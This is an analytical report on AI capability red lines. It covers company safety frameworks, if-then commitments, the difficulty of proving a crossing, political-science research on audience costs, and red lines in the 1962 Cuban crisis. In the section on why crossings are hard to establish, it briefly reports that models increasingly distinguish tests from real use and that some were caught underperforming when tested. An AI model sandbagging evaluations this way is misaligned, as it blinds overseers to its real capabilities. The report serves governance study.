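# What happens to AI capability red lines after a reported crossing

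## What a capability red line is and what counts as crossing one

A red line is a declared limit and a stated or implied response that will follow if anyone crosses it. Governments have long drawn red lines around each other's weapons and troop movements. Since 2023, companies, governments and campaigners have also drawn them around artificial intelligence (AI). These AI red lines name levels of ability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, that should trigger stronger safeguards, a pause or a ban.

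Since late 2024, several of these AI lines have drawn crossing reports, which are public claims by anyone that a system has crossed a line. Most of those reports rest on disputed or incomplete evidence. After a report, the declarer (the government, company or group that announced the line) has to choose, while others watch, whether to carry out the response, argue about the wording, rewrite the line or let the matter pass. States have faced that choice far more often than AI companies have, so their record is worth comparing with the newer AI record.

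### Demand and consequence

A red line consists of a demand that something not happen and a consequence that follows if it does. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, examine the lines that states set to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons. A state can forbid steps such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and can threaten sanctions or force in response. The demand and the consequence may not be equally clear. For example, a government that warns of grave results if its neighbour tests a bomb makes a precise demand but leaves the consequence unspecified.

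For an AI example, take the "High" level for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. This is the company's safety framework, a published document of capability thresholds and the measures attached to them. A model reaches the level if it gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. (That is the wording of version 2, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

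The description of the ability sets the demand, which is that no model should have that ability without protection in place. The hold on release is the consequence. A model crosses the line when it acquires the ability. OpenAI has broken no promise at that point, but it would break one by releasing the model without protection. "OpenAI crossed its red line" could mean either event, so the two are easy to confuse.

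A red line defined by what a system is able to do is a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than a hundred experts, uses "red lines" more broadly, for boundaries on capabilities, impact or types of use. The distinction matters when someone reports a crossing, because crossing a line about use or harm requires an incident, while a model can have an ability for months before any incident reveals it. An alarming incident may also involve a model well short of the capability threshold.

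Most capability thresholds are part of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a set measure if a model reaches a set capability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them. Karnofsky would reserve these commitments for threats that could do tens of billions of dollars or more in damage and that require safeguards that are costly or need long preparation, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. If a cheap precaution removes the risk, a developer can take it now.

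If-then commitments also have political appeal. In an earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky points out that people can sign the same commitment whether they expect a dangerous capability soon or never. Those who expect it soon foresee real safeguards, while those who never expect it foresee little more than some testing. But this postpones their disagreement, because they haven't agreed on what would show that the rule applies. They have to take up that question when a crossing is reported, while a finished product waits for release.

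### Who declares the lines

Most company thresholds go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published early versions. At Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), issued by the UK and South Korean governments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to include thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies also promised to assess whether a model had breached the thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it at all. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a nonprofit that works on AI model safety, welcomed these thresholds as "red lines" in the UK government's *Historic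 first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

In December 2024 Karnofsky named three relatively detailed frameworks. A year later METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve. By METR's count, nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

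Three details of the Seoul text matter in later disputes. First, companies may continue with a model if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so the judgement is theirs. Second, the text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but doesn't specify who should be able to do so. Third, signatories may define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. A very capable model with good safeguards would therefore cross a threshold based on capability, with the safeguards as the response, but would not cross one based on remaining risk.

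Governments also declare red lines, though so far often indirectly. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The legal texts that METR lists alongside the company policies let companies set the level themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that covers its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document relating its practices to both. A regulator may therefore have an interest in how a company interprets a threshold that it wrote as a voluntary promise.

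Scientists and campaigners are the remaining group that declares red lines. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2024 policy paper in the journal *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others recommended if-then commitments tied to "red-line capabilities". Scientists and campaigners can make their demands as precise as they like, but they control no laboratory or police force, so someone else has to impose consequences for a crossing. Bengio and colleagues note that consensus and enforceability are known difficulties with red lines in general.

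### Why a crossing is hard to establish

Karnofsky's primer describes an experiment that would show whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Researchers would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise and give them basic equipment, the model, and a moderate amount of time and money. A control group would get everything except the model. The researchers would then count how many people in each group produced and released the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes.

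The closest substitute is a laboratory study in which volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. In another substitute, a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices over chat. This shows where expert help matters most but doesn't test an actual model. The most common tests are much simpler and consist of biology or chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is very unlikely to manage the real task, but doing well doesn't show that a model can. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that, as models improved, such tests would stop giving either reassurance or a clear sign of danger. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds in this field "can be challenging".

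Tests may understate a model's capabilities because the testers prompted it poorly or withheld useful tools, or overstate them because the model memorised similar problems in training. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that, in experiments, researchers have caught some underperforming when tested. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a system's performance before release does not reliably predict what it will do afterwards or what harm it will enable.

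Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For example, the model might guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Passing would not prove that the model has the capability in real conditions, because the test is controlled. But the developer would have no practical way to check further, and Karnofsky argues that it should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on that assumption.

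That reasoning is behind the phrase "cannot rule out", which recurs in company announcements. The phrase means that the tests no longer exclude a crossing, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model has the ability. It can apply to a model simply because the model has passed all the easy tests. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a crossing. OpenAI used the same phrase about a model's hacking ability in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026).

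Precautionary activation means applying a threshold's safeguards on that basis, without declaring that a crossing happened. There is a good case for it. Karnofsky's primer recommends a "buffer", so that the company starts the safeguards when a capability seems near, without waiting for proof. The drawback is that it can stay unclear indefinitely whether the model has the capability. Even when outsiders see the safeguards, a sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has shown it does.

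It is harder to judge whether a model has crossed a red line because the developer usually runs the tests, knows how it trained the model, and has stronger systems in-house than any outsider can examine. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside review does take place, but Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

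### Disputes over facts, words and authority

People who argue about a reported crossing may be arguing about different things. Some disputes are about what the model did, under which conditions, and with how much human help. Better tests or fuller records can in principle settle these factual disputes.

Other disputes are about what the line means. Two people can accept every test result and still disagree about whether the help was "meaningful", or whether it would "significantly help" a novice, the term in the Anthropic policy that METR quotes. The same problem arises in diplomacy. In 2012 the Obama administration's red line for Iran was clearly the acquisition of a nuclear weapon, but the Carnegie Endowment (2012) observed that the administration had never defined "acquisition". Inspectors could have measured Iran's uranium exactly and still not known whether Iran had crossed the line.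 Numerical thresholds remove some of this vagueness. xAI, for instance, sets thresholds as scores on public benchmarks, which makes it easy to tell whether a model has crossed one, but people can still dispute whether a given score has anything to do with danger.

Parties may also disagree about who decides whether a red line has been crossed. A company may hold that its safety group has final authority over its own document, while an outside tester, a regulator or a court claims a say. More data or a better definition will not settle this kind of disagreement.

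A crossing report is contested when people dispute its facts or its reading of the line. It is ambiguous when the available evidence is not enough to tell whether it is correct. Reports are often both, but a government can contest a strongly supported report, and an ambiguous one may go undisputed.

### Threats to others and promises about oneself

*Crossing the Red Line*, an article on international law, treats a state's red line as coercive diplomacy, in which the state threatens punishment to change another state's decisions. Three terms from the study of such threats also apply to AI.

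Deterrence means persuading another party not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. When deterrence works, the other party doesn't act, so successes are hard to tell apart from cases where it never meant to.

Credibility is how likely others think it is that the declared consequence will follow, so a declarer can fully intend to act and still lack credibility.

An audience cost is the support that a leader or organisation loses by declaring a commitment and then not keeping it. In theory, public threats are more believable because whoever makes them would lose support by backing down.

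The terms need some care when applied to AI, because a company's threshold is usually a promise about its own conduct, not a threat against someone else. A state that forbids a rival to test a bomb hopes the test will never happen, but a company that publishes a threshold for hacking ability may well be building the model that will reach it, and promises to have safeguards ready. The only party the threshold could deter is the company's own future management, which may be under pressure to release the model.

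States and companies also have different reasons to let a violation pass. A state avoids having to impose sanctions or go to war, while a company avoids delay. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A state accuses another party, which can deny the charge, but a company may be the suspect, the main witness and the judge. Any penalty for its broken promise has to come from outside, from customers, staff, investors or officials. A law like California's changes this by backing the company's own wording with the threat of government penalties.

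### The questions to ask of each case

The same questions serve for a Cold War missile and for a language model:

1. What was the wording of the line, in its demand and in its consequence?
2. What did somebody report, and on what evidence?
3. Who disputed the report, and was the dispute over facts, meaning or authority?
4. What did the declarer do?
5. What became of the line afterwards?

The answers to the last two questions show a line's force, meaning how much it still changes conduct. The evidence for force is how the declarer responded, the later text of the line, and what others do, such as whether rivals adopt the same limit or ignore it. Force is distinct from credibility, which is an expectation about a future response.

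The Seoul commitments allow signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons, so rewriting a red line does not by itself break them. A rewrite may clarify a vague threshold, or it may raise the threshold above the level a model has just reached. Telling which has happened requires comparing the old and new wording.

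## Do people punish leaders who declare a line and back down?

After a reported crossing, whoever declared the red line often has the least to lose by letting the matter pass, unless backing down brings public punishment, which political scientists call audience costs. They have looked for these costs in surveys, past crises and data on disputes between states, with conflicting results. Survey participants do punish leaders for broken threats, but readily forgive those with a good excuse. Historians have had trouble finding leaders who were actually punished for backing down.

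### Fearon's model of a public crisis

The theory took its present form with the game-theory model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994). The model treats a public crisis as a "war of attrition", a contest in which holding out does more harm as time passes and the side that gives up first loses. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) sets out the rules. Two states want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each can escalate, back down or attack. If either attacks, both suffer the harms of war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the state that backed down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the crisis lasts.

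Suppose that each state would lose 40 points in a war. If state A backs down, it loses 10 points for every week the crisis has lasted, while state B, whose public is more forgiving, loses only 5. After four weeks, A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, so from then on it won't back down. B doesn't reach that point until week eight. If both governments know all this, B can work out that by week four A would sooner fight than back down. B would then have to give way and lose 20 points, so it does better to give way on the first day. A wins the prize without a fight because its public would punish its leader more for backing down.

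In Fearon's model, as in reality, each government knows how willing it is to fight but can only guess at the other side's willingness, which is why opponents can learn something from a public threat. The penalty at home for backing down grows as the confrontation continues, so leaders who would never fight tend to back down early. Opponents can therefore infer that those who stay are, on average, more willing to fight. A private warning reveals less, because a leader can drop it without anyone at home noticing.

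Fearon concluded that once a crisis is under way, the side with lower audience costs is more likely to back down, and that publicly known differences in military strength or stakes have no direct effect on which side does. He therefore expected democracies to back down less often than other states and to signal their intentions more clearly. Audience costs can also be dangerous, because both leaders may pass the point at which retreat would be worse for them than war before either has learned enough about the other.

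Higher audience costs can also be a disadvantage. Özyurt changes one assumption in the model, so that some leaders are stubborn and never back down, and other leaders can imitate them. A bluffing leader will wait another week only if the chance that the rival gives way in that week makes up for the extra audience cost. The rival's rate of giving way must therefore equal c/(v + tc), where c is the waiting leader's weekly audience cost, v is the value of the prize and t is the number of weeks so far. If the prize is worth 100, then at the start B gives way at a rate of 10 per cent a week and A at only 5 per cent. Holding out for several weeks is therefore stronger evidence of stubbornness from B than from A. Özyurt shows that B's reputation for stubbornness can outweigh A's larger audience cost if the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or if stubborn leaders were likely from the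 start.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader can also show seriousness by spending money. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes between tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they create audience costs that they incur only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, because a threat that works incurs no audience costs, whereas a government has to pay for mobilised troops even if the other side gives way. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, and a leader who does it may end up fighting over something that wasn't worth a war.

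AI companies can send both kinds of signal. A company that publishes a promise not to release a dangerous model without safeguards ties its hands, but only to the extent that others hold it to the promise. A company that builds the safeguards before any model needs them sinks costs. Even someone who doubts that anybody would punish a broken promise can still take account of money already spent. Unlike a pure sunk cost, the early spending also makes the promised response cheaper. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types of signal to Fearon's pair and finds in experiments that each of the four can improve credibility when the costs are high.

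### What people punish in surveys

All of this depends on audiences punishing leaders who back down. Michael Tomz tested whether they do in a survey experiment, *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) describes and extends his experiment. Tomz's respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president says from the start that the United States will stay out. In another, the president threatens to send troops but doesn't send them. The United States doesn't fight in either version, so the difference in approval measures the effect of the empty threat, which lowered approval by 16 percentage points. Tomz varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, and the American interests at stake, so that the result wouldn't depend on one particular story. When explaining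 their disapproval, 72 per cent of respondents said that the president had said one thing and done another.

Leaders can also break their word by acting after they promised not to. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln declared there would be no invasion of the southern states. After the attack on Fort Sumter he still wrote that he did not intend to invade Virginia, "as I understand the word invasion". By late July his army had fought and lost a battle there. Levy and colleagues call this "backing in", as opposed to "backing out" of a threat. They asked whether people punish both.

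By the same reasoning, an AI company backs in when it releases a model without the safeguards it had promised to wait for.

In the summer of 2014, Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each to one of six versions of the invasion story. The table shows the share of each group who approved, strongly or somewhat, of how the president handled the situation.

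| What the president said at first | What the president did | New information cited? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | No | 53% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
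| The US will stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

The fair comparison is between presidents who took the same final action. Among those who stayed out and cited no new information, the one who had threatened to fight lost 22 points (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 30). Among those who sent troops, the one who had promised to stay out lost 12 points (4 to 19). The sample was more male, better educated and much younger than the country, with 86 per cent under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. The researchers found similar results when they analysed such demographic groups separately.

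The 12-point loss for backing in is the relevant result for self-binding promises. It is smaller than the penalty for a broken threat, and the follow-up questions suggest that it also differs in kind. Backing out raised the share of respondents who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while backing in raised it by only 8. But the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises rose by more than 30 points in both cases. If people judge companies the same way, a company that releases a model it had promised to hold back might keep its reputation for competence but find that few people believe its next promise. That is a guess, since nobody in the experiment was judging a company, but it is a reason to look at whether people believe a declarer's later promises as well as at its popularity.

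Levy and colleagues suspect that wording explains part of the difference. When the president made the threat, he said what would trigger a response, so respondents could easily tell that he had broken it. The promise to stay out had no conditions, and respondents may have understood it to mean "at this time". Companies usually state the conditions for their thresholds, which ought to make a breach easier to recognise than it was in the experiment, provided outsiders can tell whether the conditions have been met. The researchers left the effect of different wordings for a later study.

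Part of the penalty for backing down may be disapproval of the original threat. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, separated disapproval of inconsistency from disapproval of belligerence. According to a summary titled *Two Types of Audience Costs?*, audiences penalise leaders for inconsistency and also for threatening force in the first place. In Tomz's comparison, only the president who backed down had made a threat, so the measured penalty includes any dislike of the threat itself. In the comparison for backing in, the president who kept to the original position had made the threat, so dislike of threats makes the penalty look smaller. If the two kinds of disapproval simply add up, losses of 22 points for backing down and 12 for backing in imply about 17 points for inconsistency and 5 for threatening force. Levy and colleagues don't make this calculation,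 and the assumption behind it is crude. Still, the penalties for breaking a threat and for breaking a promise of restraint may differ by less than the raw gap of 10 points.

Other surveys support the basic finding. Davies and Johns (2013), in *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, ran a similar experiment with 2,235 people in Britain and also found audience costs, though their size varied. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, compared backing down after a threat with all of a president's other options, including going to war. They concluded that audience costs can grow so large that a president would in some circumstances rather fight a war without winning it than back down.

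### New information as an excuse

In two of the six groups, respondents read that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed with the change. A president who backed out for this reason had 65 per cent approval, 14 points more than one who had stayed out all along. The justification raised approval by 36 points for a president who broke a threat and by 10 points for one who broke a promise to stay out. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, the new information by slightly more.

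They took this part of the design from Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, whose *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) had found a weaker version of the same pattern. In it, 39 per cent approved of a president who made a threat and then dropped it because of new information, compared with 33 per cent for one who never got involved, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A good excuse therefore seems to remove most of the penalty for an empty threat, but it's doubtful that it makes a leader more popular than one who stayed out. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, quote an earlier draft in which Levendusky and Horowitz wrote that "audience costs shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis.

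This is the survey finding most relevant to ambiguous reports. If nobody can establish whether a line was crossed, the declarer can say that a closer look found no crossing, and the surveys suggest that many people will accept that. The excuse is sometimes true. Snyder and Borghard mention that the Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua once it realised that the Soviet Union wasn't sending MiG fighters there.

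The surveys probably make the excuse look stronger than it would be in a real dispute, though. Every respondent read that the invasion had continued, so the crossing was certain and the new information was only about whether a response made sense. The researchers also presented that information as fact, backed by experts whom nobody contradicted, whereas other experts usually do contradict the declarer after a contested report. The excuse would probably work best where outsiders can't check it, for example when the only evidence comes from a company's tests of an unreleased model.

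### The search for audience costs in history

Snyder and Borghard doubt that this punishment matters much outside surveys. They point out that a survey draws the respondent's attention to the broken threat, while news coverage of a real crisis may not. They reviewed international crises since 1945, concentrating on those in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They found no clear example of what would be the decisive case for the theory, a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through.

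One reason is that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit them to acting. Snyder and Borghard cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that committed a leader to something new. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than explicit threats of military action. The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left it free to do almost anything.

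Leaders who have to back down can explain it in many ways. They can argue that the threat didn't cover what the opponent did, that a minor gesture such as an Olympic boycott has already carried it out, or that the real response will come later. A company with a loosely worded threshold can make the same arguments.

Snyder and Borghard also think the public cares more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. Defenders of the theory like to cite the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising diplomatic letters, and observers thought this left him unable to back down. But the British public was furious with France before he published anything, so voters might have punished him for giving way whatever he had put in the letters.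 Snyder and Borghard do find audience costs in a few crises, but only as a secondary influence, and only where the public already wanted a hard line.

The Suez crisis of 1956 should have been an easy case for the theory, because it involved the clearest ultimatum that they found. They class it as one in which the democracy backed down and its public didn't punish the leader. They also doubt that an authoritarian government on the receiving end of a threat thinks about audience costs at all, since people tend to see an opponent as more united than it really is. Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar view of the evidence in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). According to the encyclopaedia entry *Audience cost*, a study of a dozen great-power crises found no sign of audience costs in them. (Barack Obama drew his line on chemical weapons in Syria in the same year.)

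Supporters of the theory have a reply, which the political scientist Kenneth Schultz set out in 2001. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for dropping a threat won't make it unless they mean to carry it out. The larger the audience cost, the less often leaders will incur it, so the theory predicts that the historical record will contain hardly any punished leaders.

Snyder and Borghard accept that this kind of selection happens but think the reply goes too far. The theory requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and some leaders do back down, so historians can observe what happens to them. Schultz's own statistical work also suggests another reason democracies' threats tend to succeed. He found that democratic leaders avoid irrevocable threats unless the opposition party agrees with the policy, so foreign governments may be responding to that unity.

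The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If leaders avoid clear threats because they fear having to keep them, then audience costs are real, but they mainly affect how leaders word their red lines and do less to make leaders enforce them. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on red lines. A company that expects outsiders to hold it to its thresholds has the same reason to word them loosely.

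The research is harder to apply to red lines because they are often set long before a crisis. As Snyder and Borghard note, most studies look at threats that leaders make during a crisis, while the public is paying attention. A company may publish a threshold a year or more before anyone reports a crossing, and by then much of its audience may have forgotten the promise or never heard of it.

### Estimates from disputes between states

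In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco try to measure the penalty a country incurs if it backs down from a dispute while its opponent keeps going. They model pairs of countries that choose each month between peace, crisis and war. Using monthly records of disputes from 1993 to 2007, they estimate the penalties, one for each country, that best explain what the countries did. Countries in the model foresee the penalty and take it into account when they choose, so the method can detect it even when a country seldom incurs it.

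The estimates fit much of Fearon's account. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco looked at each pair twice, once from either side. In 78 per cent of cases a higher penalty makes a country stand firm more often, and in 75 per cent it makes the opponent give way more often. In 81 per cent it also makes the country start more disputes, presumably because it expects to do better in them. Even so, in two-thirds of cases disputes become rarer in the long run, because other countries avoid picking a fight with an opponent that won't back down. (These figures count the cases in which an effect appears and don't give its size.)

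The penalty seems to depend on what the public can find out and on who the opponent is. A free press can greatly increase it. A long-standing rival lowers it so much that leaders of democracies with rivals face roughly the same penalty as leaders of autocracies with legal rules for removing them, such as China. The effect of a free press suggests that an audience needs a source of information that the leader doesn't control. For AI companies, that source might be outside testers, journalists or employees who speak up.

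These results are good evidence that states suffer a penalty for backing down, but they don't settle the argument with Snyder and Borghard. The model applies the penalty to any country that steps back first, whether or not its leader had threatened anything, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco take no position on what causes it. It could equally come from voters who dislike broken promises or from voters who wanted to win.

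### When a response is worth its cost

In the surveys the crossing was certain, whereas most reported crossings of AI red lines leave room for doubt. The following example is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers, of how doubt changes the declarer's choice. Let q be the audience's belief, between 0 and 1, that the line was crossed. Let a be the audience cost of ignoring a real crossing, c the cost of responding, and f the further cost if the response turns out to be a false alarm. A declarer who cares only about these costs will respond when

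q·a > c + (1 − q)·f

The left side is the expected cost of doing nothing, and the right side is the expected cost of responding. Rearranging gives the level of belief at which a response becomes worthwhile:

q > (c + f) / (a + f)

Suppose the response is to withhold a finished model for several months, with a = 50, c = 20 and f = 30. Then q must exceed 50/80, or 0.625, so an audience that thinks a crossing is only slightly more likely than not won't get this declarer to withhold the model. Now suppose the response is to add some monitoring and restrict a few uses while testing continues, so that c = 5 and f = 5. Then q only has to exceed 10/55, or about 0.18. Precautionary activation is a mild response like this, and the lower threshold is a reason a company might choose it when its tests can't rule out a crossing.

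If the audience accepts the declarer's excuses for inaction and a falls from 50 to 20, the severe response is worthwhile only if q exceeds 1, which is impossible. The declarer therefore won't choose it even when everyone regards the crossing as proven. The mild response is still worthwhile once q exceeds 0.4.

The example assumes that a mild response satisfies the audience. If the line promised a pause and the company only adds monitoring, people may reasonably see that as backing down, and the company then bears much of the audience cost on top of the expense of the response. The example also treats q as fixed, but a company that runs its own tests has some control over what its audience believes and saves money if the tests stay inconclusive. The example also leaves out the harm that a response might prevent. Anyone who declares a line and takes that harm seriously should be willing to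 act on weaker evidence than these numbers imply.

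## Cuba, 1962: eleven red lines in one crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, weeks after President John F. Kennedy had publicly warned against it. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Kennedy had held back most of the punishment his advisers had prepared and used the threat of it to get the missiles out. The models in the previous section do not include this option, because in them a leader either stands firm or backs down.

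Dan Altman, who co-wrote the study of nuclear red lines described earlier, used declassified records to examine eleven red lines from the crisis. He was testing two popular beliefs, both of which he thinks need amending: that whoever declares a red line loses credibility by not punishing a violation, and that deterrence requires an unambiguous line.

Altman uses process tracing, which means reconstructing events in enough detail to check each step a theory predicts. If unpunished violations destroy credibility, the records should show the violator noticing the lack of punishment, concluding that the threats are empty and pushing further. Where events depart from that sequence, the researcher looks for the reason.

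Studying the crisis requires records from the time, because participants misremember. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, says in his memoir that he suggested a public warning to Moscow after talking to the Soviet ambassador on 4 September. But the White House tapes show him arguing for one at a meeting that ended an hour before that conversation, when a draft already existed.

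### The September warning

Republican senators were accusing Kennedy of hiding a Soviet missile base. On 29 August a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, had photographed eight sites for anti-aircraft missiles, which the administration regarded as defensive. Kennedy wanted to announce the sites before the news leaked, and his advisers spent much of 4 September arguing about what else the announcement should say. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains transcripts of their discussions.

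The State Department's draft promised "immediate and appropriate" action if the Soviets put a "significant offensive capability" in Cuban hands. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, objected that Cuba already had 16 Soviet MiG fighters. Robert Kennedy saw that a congressman could then say the Soviets had already crossed the line and ask why the president was doing nothing. Another draft described Soviet aid as close to violating the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 American warning to European powers to keep out of the hemisphere. The president cut that as "so vague". Kennedy suggested forbidding ground-to-ground missiles, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, accepted that these might be a strong enough basis for a threat. He objected to saying only "offensive weapons", because he didn't know what an offensive weapon was and some people might count tanks.

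They were much less precise about the consequence. McNamara was worried about audience costs. He thought Congress and the public would use a firm statement as "a lever" against the president unless the government had already agreed what to do, which it had not. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had the impression from an early analysis that the United States wouldn't have to act even if nuclear missiles arrived, while Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought it would. Rusk then found wording that committed them to neither view.

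The *Statement on Cuba*, as published by Teaching American History, says there was no evidence of an organised Soviet-bloc combat force, Russian military bases, a breach of the treaty on the American base at Guantánamo, offensive ground-to-ground missiles, or any other significant offensive capability. It adds, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise."

Naftali and Zelikow point out that the missiles were already on their way, so the warning came too late to influence the decision to send them. Khrushchev could still have turned the ships round in response, but he didn't.

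Kennedy's September warnings about missiles in Cuba did influence him. On 16 October, after a U-2 had photographed the missile sites, he told his advisers that he should have said in September that "we don't care". Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* quotes the rest of the remark, in which Kennedy said he thought the United States' risks would increase if it did nothing after saying it wouldn't allow the missiles. In his televised address of 22 October, he accused the Soviets of defying his public warnings of 4 and 13 September.

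The Soviets also violated the demand about combat forces. They sent roughly 41,000 troops, far more than Washington knew about, and most of them eventually went home. Altman attributes their departure mainly to worsening relations between Moscow and the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, and less to American threats. The United States had warned against both missiles and troops in the same sentence, with the same vague consequence, but its response to the troops was much weaker than its confrontation over the missiles.

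### The blockade

In his address, Kennedy also drew a new line at sea, where the navy would turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. He called this a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war in international law. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, from JFK: The Last Speech, he set the line 500 miles from Cuba, and his advisers picked two Soviet ships, the *Gagarin* and the *Kimovsk*, for boarding.

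Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 24 October that Soviet captains would not obey the blockade. But his government had already ordered most of the ships carrying arms to turn round, and *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2004) records that they turned back without trying to run the blockade. The next day the US navy let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, go on to Cuba. Kennedy broke no promise by letting it through, because he had forbidden only weapons and a tanker couldn't carry missiles. If he had announced that no Soviet ship would pass, he would have had to stop the tanker by force or visibly back down.

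### The spy plane

On 23 October Kennedy and his advisers agreed in private that if an anti-aircraft missile brought down a U-2, American aircraft would destroy the site that had fired it. Four days later a Soviet crew in Cuba shot one down and killed the pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Local commanders had given the order without asking Moscow. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to carry out the agreed strike, but he refused.

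That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him that the president was under strong pressure to return fire if anyone shot at American planes again, and that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missiles. In exchange, it would promise not to invade Cuba. It would also withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided the Soviets kept that part of the deal secret. Khrushchev accepted the public terms the next morning.

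By the usual standard, Kennedy failed to enforce a red line. But the 23 October decision was internal, and the Soviet crew may not have known the line existed. The decision is therefore weaker evidence about declared red lines than the September warning.

### The window of credibility

Altman argues that a violation opens a "window of credibility", a short period in which the violator fears retaliation. During that period, the declarer can offer not to retaliate in return for a concession. Altman sees this as amending the belief that unpunished violations damage credibility, since they still may if the declarer lets the period pass without acting or asking for anything.

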